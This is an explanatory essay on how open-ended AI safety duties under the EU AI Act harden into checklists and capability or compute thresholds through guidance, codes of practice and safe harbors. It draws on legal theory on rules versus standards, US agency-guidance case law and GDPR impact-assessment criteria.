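# How open-ended AI safety duties turn into checklists through guidance, safe harbors and codes of practice

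## What is a standard, what is a rule, and how do risk duties differ from capability rules?

Safety laws often require firms to achieve a result without listing the steps. For example, a factory owner must take reasonable care, or a manufacturer must keep the risk from a product acceptable. Governments have begun to place such duties on companies that develop artificial intelligence, especially providers of general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields and which other firms use to build products. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its Article 55, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The article does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

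Someone other than the legislature usually settles that amount. Regulators publish their reading of the law, statutes protect firms that take listed steps, and officials and companies draft codes of practice. After some years, a compliance officer may work from the list and seldom open the statute. Hardening, which legal scholars also call rulification, is the process by which an open duty acquires fixed, specific content without an amendment to the statute. A particular worry with AI is that a duty about the probability and severity of harm may become a duty about a model's test results.

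### Speed limits and safe driving

*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) contrasts a speed limit of 65 miles per hour with a law that drivers go "no faster than is reasonable". Under the speed limit, only the driver's speed matters, so a driver at 66 on an empty road in sunshine has broken the law, while a driver at 64 in thick fog has not. Under the reasonableness law, a judge must consider the fog, the traffic and the state of the road, and decide whether the driver's speed was reasonable.

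The speed limit is a rule: a legal duty whose content lawmakers fix in advance, so that compliance turns on a few specified facts. "Drive safely" is a standard: a legal duty in open terms, such as "reasonable" or "acceptable risk", whose content someone settles when applying it. (Engineers also use the word "standard" for the specifications that standards bodies publish. Those are "technical standards" throughout.)

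Rules and standards differ in when their content is decided. Lawmakers determine a rule's content in advance and leave a standard's content for later, a distinction that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes from the legal economist Louis Kaplow. For Korobkin, "later" means when a judge, jury or administrator decides a dispute. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which calls standards "principles", puts it earlier, when the firm interprets the duty and acts on its interpretation, with the regulator checking afterwards. The difference matters for AI because a developer that must decide this week whether to release a model cannot wait for a court. It writes down its own answer, and much then depends on whether the regulator accepts it.

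Few laws are pure rules or pure standards. Korobkin treats the two as ends of a spectrum. A speed limit, for example, becomes more like a standard if courts excuse drivers who speed to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to hospital. Standards become more like rules just as often. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, the court held that contracts excusing a service provider's negligence are unenforceable if they violate public policy, and listed six characteristics that bear on whether they do. Korobkin still classes the result as a standard because the list alone does not settle most cases, but the list gives lawyers far more guidance than the phrase "public policy" would.

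### What the duty measures

Whether a duty is a rule or a standard depends on its form, which is separate from whether it measures risk or capability. It is easy to confuse the two by treating risk as inherently vague and capability as inherently precise.

A risk duty is an obligation framed by the probability and severity of harm. The AI Act's own definition has exactly these parts. Article 3(2), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The definition contains no unit, no formula for combining the two quantities and no ceiling. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*, a research project with Carnegie Mellon University as partner, *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*

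 points out that this wording implies numbers, while the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative view. The amending regulation of July 2026, which EUR-Lex publishes, changed other definitions in Article 3 and left this one alone.

A capability rule is an obligation that a model's abilities, as tests measure them, trigger or satisfy. It has no term for how likely anyone is to come to harm. Form and measure vary independently, which gives four kinds of duty:

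| | Standard | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks (AI Act, Article 55) | A rocket launch may expose the public to at most 0.0001 expected casualties (US launch regulations) |
| Capability | Developers must test their models for "dangerous capabilities" | Developers may not release a model that completes over half of a named set of hacking tasks (invented example) |

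The launch limit shows that a duty about risk can be as definite as a speed limit. US federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, require that the expected number of casualties among the public not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴, excluding people in aircraft and staff of neighboring operations. To find the expected number, an analyst multiplies the probability of each possible accident by the casualties it would cause and adds up the results. A launch with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident with ten casualties, and no other hazard, exactly meets the limit (0.00001 × 10 = 0.0001). The regulations also limit the risk to each individual. IAASS, an international association for space safety, explains an older section as barring a launch if anyone's chance of becoming a casualty exceeds one in a million. Neither limit is based on the rocket's power, so a large rocket flying over empty ocean may be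 allowed when a small one flying over a city is not.

"Dangerous capabilities", by contrast, is a term about capability that is quite open. Schuett and colleagues give, as an example of a possible rule, a requirement that developers evaluate every frontier system (one at or beyond the most advanced level) for dangerous capabilities before release. The requirement to test is a rule, since a developer either ran an evaluation or did not. But somebody still has to decide which abilities are dangerous and at what level. The AI Act has a similar term, "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever the best models improve.

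True capability rules are harder to find in legislation, which is why the example is invented. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, wrote that regulators had not yet used capability thresholds, although three leading developers had adopted them as company policy. The AI Act's best-known number, 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that go into training a model), belongs to a rule about computing power. Schuett and colleagues call computing power a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk.

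### How a duty hardens

Korobkin illustrates the mechanism with a law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. A court holds that an apartment without heat is not habitable. If three later courts examine the same facts afresh and agree, the duty is still a standard, applied consistently. If the second court instead cites the first as establishing that an unheated apartment is always uninhabitable, the duty now contains a rule. If courts come to treat leaks, insects and running water the same way, the standard becomes nearly a pure rule without any change to the statute.

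A regulator that turns a standard into a rule can choose what the new trigger measures. For rocket launches, it could turn "keep the risk to the public acceptable" into a ceiling on expected casualties, and the duty would still concern probability and severity. If it limited engine thrust instead, the duty would concern what the rocket can do. Replacing "drive safely" with a speed limit is like limiting thrust, because speed is something that contributes to danger rather than a measure of the danger itself.

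AI rules can limit risk directly or limit a model's capabilities. Koessler and colleagues sketch a numerical risk limit under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage may rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to depend on such limits. They recommend setting a risk limit, tracing how a model's abilities could lead to harm, finding the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and using that level for most decisions. A capability threshold that a developer derives this way includes a judgment about risk, which can become outdated if attackers multiply or defenses improve and nobody repeats the derivation.

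### Evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers might give it software with hidden flaws and count how many it finds, or ask it to solve problems that arise in a biology laboratory. A threshold is a level, chosen beforehand, at which further action is required. A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as monitoring for misuse, restricting access, or protecting the model from theft.

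Company frameworks combine the three. Koessler and colleagues describe an approach in which a developer may take a risky step, such as release, if the model is below the capability threshold, or if it is above the threshold and the developer has added adequate safeguards. Capability thresholds are appealing largely because capability is easier to evaluate than risk. But risk also depends on how many malicious people would use the model, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Two models with identical biology scores can therefore pose very different risks if one developer serves only vetted laboratories and the other lets anyone download the model.

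### Guidance, safe harbors and codes of practice

Guidance is a regulator's published, non-binding view of what a law requires. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), a circular from the US aviation regulator, describes one method of showing compliance with part of the launch regulations and includes advice for operators who prefer to propose another method.

A safe harbor is a provision that protects a firm from some or all liability under an open duty if the firm takes specified steps. The EU's 2026 amendments contain a similar clause. High-risk AI systems that meet certain conditions in a separate cybersecurity regulation are "deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

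A code of practice is a set of agreed measures that firms may follow to show that they meet a legal duty. The chief example for AI is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, under which providers define their own tiers of systemic risk. According to a recital in the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. In EU law, that presumption means that anyone who follows a recognized technical standard is assumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

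### The central question

A risk duty for AI becomes a de facto capability rule if, in practice, officials use only a model's capability results to judge whether the duty has been met. Any sensible risk assessment will use test results, and a regulator that considers them alongside evidence about safeguards, users and past incidents is still applying a risk duty.

The capability thresholds in company documents are evidence of what developers measure, but not yet of what a regulator will accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found such thresholds to be the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in those terms. More importantly, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that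 OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition. Without that link, a regulator can check the threshold but cannot tell what risk it represents.

The best evidence of whether a risk duty has become a capability rule would come from comparing pairs of cases. Suppose two providers report the same capability scores, but one has strong safeguards and few users while the other has weak safeguards and many users. If the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such providers, reaches the same verdict on both and gives the scores as its reason, the duty has become a capability rule in practice. Different verdicts, with reasons that refer to safeguards or release, would be evidence that it has not. Low scores need the closest attention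 because a regulator may stop asking questions once a model falls below the threshold. High scores usually lead to an inspection of safeguards. Even an official who only checks those safeguards against a list is considering more than capability, though hardly assessing the probability of harm. The clearest counterexample would be the AI Office finding a provider in breach because of how it released a model that scored below every threshold.

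## Why do open-ended duties turn into specific rules?

### Kaplow's cost model

Lawmakers must decide the details of a rule before anyone uses it. To set a speed limit, they must find out how fast people can safely drive in rain, at night and in heavy traffic, then choose a number. A standard such as "drive safely" takes almost no work to write, but every driver, police officer and judge must then work out what it means on a particular road. Louis Kaplow modeled this difference economically in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his model, rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so the better choice depends largely on how often people will apply the law.

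As an invented example, suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 each time. After n uses, the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 20 + 5n. The totals are equal at 20 uses, and after that the rule costs less.

| Number of uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 45 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
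| 100 | 200 | 520 |

People use a law when they consult it before acting, as well as when a court applies it, and Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* explains how this changes Kaplow's calculation. In the simplest version, nobody looks up the law in advance, and the legislature compares the cost of writing a rule with the cost of judging one accident multiplied by the expected number of accidents. In another version, people look up rules, which are easy to read, but not standards, because they would have to study past cases to predict what a court would do. A rule then has a further benefit, since people who know what the law requires can choose better precautions. If each use of the standard also cost a firm 4 more in legal advice than the rule would, the rule would save 8 per use instead of 4, and the two would break even at 10 uses.

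Frequent use favors a rule only if the cases are similar. Korobkin points out that standards do better when the facts vary so widely that lawmakers would need many rules to cover them, or when the right answer changes quickly. He gives the example of a safety device that becomes cheaper as technology improves, so that a manufacturer might reasonably leave it out one year but have no excuse the next. Lawmakers would have to rewrite a rule about the device, but a duty to install any device that justifies its cost would stay correct. On the invented figures, a rule that needed rewriting every year would have to be used 25 times a year to match a standard already in force (100 + 25 = 5 × 25).

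### How decisions accumulate

Legislatures often write standards even for disputes that they expect to recur. The Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, forbids contracts "in restraint of trade", and Schneider (1992) notes in *Discretion and Rules* that Congress left the courts and the executive to supply the meaning. This is less wasteful than the table suggests, because courts follow precedent. In Kaplow's account, the first court to apply a standard can decide what it requires, as the legislature put off doing, and later courts that follow that decision are applying a rule.

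In the example, the rule costs 80 more to write than the standard, which is roughly the cost of deciding what the law should require. If the first court spends 80 on that question and 1 on applying the answer, and each of the next 19 cases costs 1, the total is 20 + 81 + 19 = 120, the same as under the rule. After 100 cases, both totals are 200. Waiting saves the 80 if no dispute ever arises, and otherwise lets a court decide the question with real facts to work from. But people who have to act before the first decision can only guess what the law requires.

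Courts seldom do all of this work at once. A judge can settle the dispute at hand for 5 and has little reason to spend 81 to benefit people outside the case. Courts usually fill in a duty's content a little at a time, as in Korobkin's example of the "habitable" apartment.

Coenen (2014) explains in *Rules Against Rulification* that, within a hierarchy of courts, standards harden into rules more easily than rules soften into standards. A lower court can add detail to a higher court's standard without contradicting it, unless the higher court has forbidden such additions, which Coenen calls a "rule against rulification". But if the higher court has held that people must be "at least five feet tall" to board a fairground ride, a lower court that softens this to "reasonably tall" admits people whom the higher court excluded, and it has to explain why.

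Posner doubts that lawmakers make anything like Kaplow's calculation. They would need to estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the chance of an accident under each and the price of legal advice. A legislature could hold hearings to learn all this, but it would first have to decide whether they were worth holding, and by the end it would know enough to write the rule. He thinks courts and legislatures mostly imitate earlier law. Courts derive a rule when past cases with recurring facts were decided the same way for similar reasons, and they fall back on a standard when past cases are few or inconsistent.

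His objection is compatible with Kaplow's calculation of when replacing an open-ended duty with specific rules saves money, but it weakens the claim that the savings cause the change. If lawmakers imitate, the content of the eventual rule depends on what they can copy. For AI, that includes the capability thresholds that developers have already written into their own safety frameworks.

### Why decision-makers bind themselves

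*The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (Schauer 2005) argues that officials with discretion often give it up. Judges who could weigh every circumstance instead borrow rules from elsewhere or fill "decisional voids with three- and four-part tests" (quoted in Coenen). Coenen distinguishes this deliberate rule-making from the slow accumulation of precedent. Deliberate rule-making doesn't require a series of earlier cases, so an agency official could do it in the first case they handle.

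*The Tyranny of Choice and the Interpretation of Standards* (Peat, 2019) draws on a psychological finding known as the "tyranny of choice": people who face complex sets of options are less happy with what they choose, more likely to regret it and more prone to reverse it. Peat tests whether aversion to such choices might explain how courts interpret open terms such as "fairness" and "proportionality". His case is the European Court of Human Rights, which relies on consensus among European states. Consensus is attractive because counting how many countries permit a practice is simpler than deciding afresh whether a ban on it is proportionate.

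This explanation is hard to separate from ordinary workload, since a judge with two hundred files might welcome a four-part test whether or not she finds choice unpleasant. Schauer (2005) himself gave a reason to doubt it in a lecture at the International Criminal Court, *Rule-based decision-making in the development of legal institutions in political environments*. He observed that people readily see the value of rules for their subordinates but undervalue rules that would limit themselves, partly because they overestimate their own judgment. That makes it puzzling that judges would adopt tests that limit their own choices. Perhaps a test that a judge has written herself feels like an expression of her judgment and not a limit on it. The puzzle mostly disappears in an agency, where a supervisor can write the checklist and leave the inspectors to follow it.

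### Firms, officials and advisers

Firms want to know whether an action is lawful before they take it. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer that wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near a residential area. If the law permits "reasonable" disposal, the manufacturer probably has to study the health risks, the neighborhood and the cost of other sites, and can still only predict whether the disposal is lawful. Learning a moderately complex rule would probably take less work. A standard of *commercial* reasonableness might take even less, because the manufacturer would only have to find out what others in its business do. That gives firms a reason to copy one another before the regulator has published anything, and the regulator can later write down the common practice.

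Not every firm wants specific rules. A company with good lawyers and an unusual product may prefer an open-ended duty, which it can argue it has met, to a rule it would clearly fail.

Officials have to treat like cases alike and defend their decisions to superiors, courts and the press. Schneider describes how hard this is in policing, where officers usually work without direct supervision and arrest reports contain little about the alternatives they had. In one field study, police released about half the people they suspected of crimes. The *Miranda* rule, which requires officers to tell suspects their rights, was one attempt to limit police discretion. A court can check much more easily whether an officer gave the warning than whether the officer treated the suspect fairly.

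Regulators have more reason to adopt specific rules when people distrust them. In his lecture, Schauer argued that institutions whose authority is contested can gain legitimacy from published rules, because outsiders can see what the rules are and whether officials apply them to everyone. The AI Office is in a similar position, since the AI Act also covers companies based outside the EU. If it told an American developer that its risk was "unacceptable", critics could accuse it of favoring European competitors. That accusation would be harder to sustain if the developer had failed to run a required test. But specific rules also limit officials' discretion. In one of Schauer's examples, an occupational safety inspector who must enforce a specific list cannot fine a factory for a condition that looks unsafe to her but violates nothing on the list.

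Sometimes a fixed list of factors also predicts danger more accurately than expert judgment. Schauer cites research suggesting that past offenders' recorded characteristics predict their future dangerousness better than interviews by trained clinicians. Researchers can develop such predictions because they can follow many released offenders and see who reoffends. AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophic accidents, so although a checklist may make their decisions more consistent, nobody can yet show that it makes them more accurate.

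Advisers have their own reasons to prefer lists. Lawyers tend to think of law as a system of rules, and Schneider remarks that they begin to wonder whether a field with few rules, such as his own field of family law, is really law. A consultancy can write a checklist once and sell it to many clients, so Kaplow's argument about frequent use applies to its business too. An auditor can point to files showing that a company completed forty steps, but it would risk its reputation on a forecast if it certified that the company's risk was acceptable. These lists don't change the legal duty until a regulator or court accepts them, but an official who needs a list quickly may find that advisers already have one.

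### When clear rules soften

Carol Rose's *Crystals and Mud in Property Law* (1988) describes a cycle in which clear rules ("crystals") turn into vague standards ("mud") and then back into clear rules. Mortgages are one of her examples. Under early English law, a borrower who missed the repayment date lost the land, whatever the reason. The courts of equity, which could depart from the strict law to prevent unfairness, began letting late borrowers pay and keep their land. Lenders looked for contract terms and procedures that would restore certainty, and courts softened those too. People planning a deal want clear terms, but a judge deciding whether to enforce them may see that a family will lose its farm over a late payment.

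Schuman finds that US criminal sentencing has also alternated over 300 years between "determinate" systems, which use rules to set punishments, and "indeterminate" systems, which rely on standards.

These histories are evidence against any claim that standards always become rules. In a 2003 article, Schauer proposed that the two converge, because people who apply rules make them more flexible and people who apply standards make them more specific. In his lecture, he put the meeting point closer to rules. He said that equity, once the great source of exceptions, "is now a system of rules", and that common-law countries, which rely heavily on judges' decisions, have moved further towards detailed written law than civil-law countries have moved towards judicial discretion. This is a scholar's broad reading of legal history, not a measurement. He also tied the shift towards rules to political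 conflict, diversity and distrust, so discretion might last longer in a small profession whose members trust one another.

Whether a rule softens also depends on who has a reason to complain. Schauer calls a rule over-inclusive when it catches conduct that does not conflict with its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that does. Under the 65-mile-per-hour limit, a driver stopped for doing 66 on an empty road has a reason to ask for an exception, but a driver doing 64 in fog has no reason to complain that the limit is too lenient. Requests for exceptions therefore tend to expose over-inclusion, while under-inclusion may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

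A capability rule for AI could soften in the same one-sided way, because only developers whose models scored above the threshold would have a reason to bring up their safeguards and users. The rule might then work like a risk duty for high-scoring models and remain a pure capability rule for the rest.

### Frontier AI

Under Kaplow's model, AI duties can turn into specific rules even if they cover few providers, because the model depends on how often a duty is applied. The Code's drafters assumed that its Safety and Security chapter would cover only 5 to 15 providers, few enough for officials to consider each one individually. But a provider applies its duty whenever it evaluates a model or decides whether to release one, and the AI Office applies the duty again when it checks the decision. On the invented figures, five providers that each made four such decisions a year would reach the break-even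 point of 20 within a year, and fifteen would make 60.

But a good AI rule might cost much more than 100 to write, because so little is known about what it should require. If it cost 1,000, the break-even point would rise to 245 uses, which fifteen providers would take about four years to reach. By then the models and the tests might have changed so much that the regulator would have to start again. Kaplow's model therefore gives no firm prediction without an estimate of how long an AI rule would remain suitable.

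The parts of a risk duty that concern a model's capabilities are more likely to turn into specific rules than the parts that concern the probability of harm, because that is where rules save the most work. Whether a model exceeded a given score on a given test can come up in the same form at every release, and answering takes little work once someone has written the test. An estimate of how many people would use the model to attack a power grid, and how many would succeed, has to be redone whenever the attackers, the defenses or access to the model change.

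If the difficulty of making a test precise affects how it is written, safety duties would probably combine precise capability tests with loosely worded statements about likelihood. Officials could still give the likelihood statements their full weight, so such a duty would not yet be a de facto capability rule. But an official who has to give consistent and defensible reasons will be tempted to rely on the capability tests, because they include numbers.

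Precedent cannot explain much of this yet, because few court cases have dealt with the safety duties of frontier developers. Posner treats sparse case law as a reason for courts to leave a standard open. Specific rules would therefore have to come from officials who bind themselves, firms that copy one another and advisers who supply checklists. Something like precedent could still develop inside the AI Office, because an official who has accepted one provider's Safety and Security Framework would find it awkward to reject a similar document from a competitor. Unlike a court judgment, however, that first acceptance may come with no published reasons and no losing party to appeal. An agency that wants to make its reading of the law public can publish guidance without waiting for a dispute.

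## How does agency guidance come to bind?

When an agency publishes its interpretation of an open-ended duty, it usually says that the interpretation isn't binding. Many firms follow it anyway, and officials may come to treat it as settled. American lawyers have argued about this for decades, because US law makes it much harder for an agency to issue binding rules than non-binding guidance.

### Rules and guidance in American law

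Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency normally has to put a binding regulation through "notice and comment". It publishes a draft, invites anyone to comment and responds to the main objections before issuing the final text. The Act exempts from this process "general statements of policy", which announce how an agency plans to use its discretion, and "interpretative rules", which explain how it reads existing law. Lawyers call both guidance. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) cites estimates that an agency's guidance runs to twenty, forty or two hundred times as many pages as its regulations.

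Agencies can issue guidance without notice and comment because, in theory, they remain open to other approaches. A company can propose one, and the agency should consider it fairly. If officials instead apply the guidance automatically, they have made a regulation without hearing from the people who must obey it. Courts agree that policy statements must leave room for exceptions, but they disagree about whether interpretative rules must too. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 2014 that everyone should be able to tell at once whether a text is binding, but that the inquiry was "quite difficult and confused".

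### *Appalachian Power* v. EPA

The best-known judicial criticism of guidance came in a case about air pollution. In 1990 Congress required stationary sources of pollution, such as power plants, to get operating permits from state or local authorities. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could block a permit by objecting within 45 days. A 1992 EPA regulation required permits to add monitoring "sufficient to yield reliable data" about compliance if an emission limit came with no periodic testing.

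Power companies and industry associations thought the regulation only filled gaps, so if a limit already came with any test, the state just had to copy that test into the permit. But in 1998, two EPA officials signed a 19-page document called "Periodic Monitoring Guidance", which the agency put on its website. It told states to require more frequent monitoring where the existing tests were too sparse. The companies sued, and the EPA replied that the document was not binding.

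Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Appalachian Power Co v. Envtl. Protection Agency*, Judge Randolph (2000) described a familiar sequence in a passage reproduced by NACWA, an association of US clean-water agencies. Congress passes a broad statute, the agency adds regulations full of open-ended phrases, and over the years it issues circulars and memoranda explaining them, until a few words have grown into hundreds of pages. He wrote that "Law is made, without notice and comment".

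The court looked at how the EPA used the document as well as what the agency called it. The court's test for when guidance is binding includes whether the agency bases enforcement on it, as Edwards (2000), a lawyer, highlighted in a summary of the ruling for clients. The court concluded that the EPA had broadened the 1992 regulation without the required procedure, and it set the guidance aside.

The ruling gave agencies a reason to change their wording, but not necessarily their practice. Parrillo finds that courts mostly check whether a document contains mandatory language, such as "shall" instead of "may". He found only one appellate decision that clearly relied on officials' rigid behavior alone. A former head of civil enforcement at the EPA told him the agency's lawyers knew to add standard disclaimers, which would usually satisfy a court. Court cases are therefore poor evidence of how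 guidance works day to day.

### Parrillo's interviews

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied the question by interviewing 135 people who write, use or challenge guidance. The interviews took place between September 2016 and July 2017, and most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Career officials made up 26% of the group, people in industry 48%, and people in unions and other non-governmental organizations 19%. The interviews covered eight fields of regulation, with the most depth on the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Federal Agency Guidance* (Parrillo 2017) reported the findings to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, and his 2019 article drew on the same research.

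He started with well-connected people he knew through the Conference and asked each of them for further names. This is a sensible way to explore a practice that few people have studied, but it does not produce a random sample. We can use the study to explain why firms feel they must follow guidance, but not to estimate what share of them feel that way.

Firms that need advance approval are in an especially weak position. A drug company may be confident that its alternative to the FDA's guidance is lawful, but arguing about it could delay the drug, and the delay may cost more than doing what the agency suggests. Other firms deal with the same officials year after year and want to keep their goodwill. Goodwill matters most when regulations are so complicated that an inspector could always find some violation. Parrillo also found pressure from inside firms, where some employees have their own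 reasons to favor following guidance.

A firm that doesn't expect to need an agency's approval or have a long relationship with it still has to consider the risk of an enforcement case. Whether it follows guidance depends on how likely the agency is to notice a departure, what a defense would cost even if the firm won, how likely the firm is to lose, and how large the penalty would be. A small workshop that never expects an inspection, for example, has little reason to read the guidance. Parrillo found weak incentives to follow guidance in some fields, including consumer protection under the Federal Trade Commission and workplace safety outside large firms.

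Officials have their own reasons to refuse exceptions. Other companies may complain if a competitor gets special treatment, and journalists, campaigners and members of Congress may suspect favoritism. One exception can also prompt many similar requests. An agency could deal with these problems by explaining each exception and granting it to everyone in the same position, which Parrillo calls "principled flexibility". But this takes more work than refusing, because someone has to study each request, get approval from senior officials and tell colleagues about the decision.

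In an influential 1992 article, the law professor Robert Anthony had argued that agencies often meant their guidance to bind while telling courts that it did not. Parrillo disagrees about the motive. He concludes that officials are normally not trying to coerce firms in bad faith, and that most of the pressure comes from the regulatory systems Congress created. Officials have an obvious interest in giving this account, although about three-quarters of his interviewees worked outside the agencies. (Of those 100 outsiders, 58 were former officials, so they were less independent than the figure suggests.)

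If Parrillo is right about the causes, telling officials to keep an open mind will do little to stop guidance from turning an open-ended duty into a fixed one. Even if every FDA official welcomed alternatives, a drug company would still feel pressure to follow the guidance, because it would have to risk a delay to find out whether the agency would accept another approach.

### Guidelines in EU law

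EU guidelines, the counterpart to agency guidance, are not law either. A company that departs from a guideline breaks the law only if it also breaches the underlying legislation. The Court of Justice, not the authority that wrote the guideline, has the final word on what that legislation means.

An authority that publishes guidelines limits its own freedom. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), companies in a heating-pipe cartel challenged fines that the European Commission had calculated using its own published guidelines. The Court of Justice held that such guidelines are not rules of law that the Commission must always follow, but that it must give reasons compatible with equal treatment if it departs from them in an individual case. A company that has relied on a guideline can therefore use it against the authority that wrote it.

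A US agency that never departs from its guidance may thus be accused of making a regulation improperly, while the Commission runs a legal risk if it departs from its guidelines without a good explanation. The difference is one of degree, since US courts also expect agencies to explain changes of course. But an EU official who follows a guideline has less to explain than one who makes an exception, so numbers in guidelines tend to persist.

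### High risk under the GDPR

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows how guidelines can turn an open-ended risk duty into a count. Article 35 requires an organization to do an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The article gives three examples but no general method for deciding how likely or how high a risk must be. An organization that wrongly skips the assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

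In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national privacy regulators, published guidelines with nine criteria:

- evaluating or scoring people
- making automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- monitoring people systematically
- using sensitive or highly personal data
- processing data on a large scale
- matching or combining datasets
- processing data about vulnerable people
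- using new technology or using existing technology in a new way
- preventing people from exercising a right or using a service

As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two of the criteria requires an assessment. A company that systematically monitors its employees' computers meets two, because the regulators count employees as vulnerable in relation to their employer. An online magazine that sends the same daily digest to a large mailing list meets only the scale criterion, so it probably needs no assessment.

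The regulators allowed exceptions to the count. One criterion may be enough to require an assessment, and an organization may decide that its processing is not high-risk even though it meets two or more, but it should document its reasons. Once two criteria are met, a privacy officer is safer doing the assessment, because skipping it means writing a justification that a regulator may later reject.

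National lists then added more detail. Article 35 requires each regulator to publish a list of the kinds of processing that need an assessment. In 2018 the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, reviewed draft lists from 22 regulators and pressed them to be consistent. It advised, for example, that using biometric data to identify people should require an assessment only when at least one other criterion is also met. The practice of counting criteria had thus moved from non-binding guidelines into lists that the legislation requires.

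The nine criteria describe the processing and the people it affects, much as a capability test describes a model. None of them is an estimate of the probability or severity of harm. But the number of criteria met only determines whether an organization must carry out an assessment. The assessment itself must still cover the risks to people and measures to reduce them, so this part of the duty remains a risk duty.

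### Computing power and general-purpose AI

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

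The Commission considered it impossible to list every ability that makes a model general, and it wanted a test that developers could apply easily. It chose training compute, the total number of operations used in training, which combines the size of a model with the amount of training data. A common approximation is six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³). The Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

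The figure depends heavily on which models the Commission used as references. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that the consultation draft used 10²², a tenth of the final figure. The Commission explained that some of its original reference models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research. It held a month-long public consultation between the two versions, so the process was more open than the one behind much American guidance.

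The Commission also has to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties. Under its guidelines, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines again include a number for judging this.

| Question | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a general-purpose model? | Over 10²³ operations, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Guidelines |
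| Has a modifier become a provider? | Modification uses over one-third of the original training compute | Guidelines |
| Does the law presume high-impact capabilities? | Over 10²⁵ operations | AI Act, Article 51(2) |

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. The threshold is a weakness if the concern is risk, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could greatly increase the risk but takes only a tiny fraction of the original compute.

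All the figures in the guidelines are "indicative", and the Commission promises to consider individual cases. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. But this qualification is easy to lose. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, says the criteria together act as "a rebuttable presumption". BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), published five days after the guidelines, goes further and says without qualification that models over the threshold with the listed abilities "are considered to be GPAI models", so a client who reads only that sentence will think the Act contains a rule.

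A numerical threshold also requires rules for calculating it. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used for all 100 when checking whether it has reached 10²⁵. If it trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs (distillation), it need not count the compute used to build the larger model. Estimates may be off by up to 30%. These rules make the calculation more uniform, but because they exclude distillation, two models with similar abilities can have very different totals.

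The 10²³ and 10²⁵ figures appear to have stayed the same since 2025. A legal update on Mondaq dates the guidelines containing the 10²³ figure to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's publication page gives 18 July 2025, so the later year is probably a slip. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* reports that the guidelines the Commission issued in July 2026 concern transparency. The Commission can revise the 10²³ figure by amending its guidelines, but changing the 10²⁵ figure requires a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

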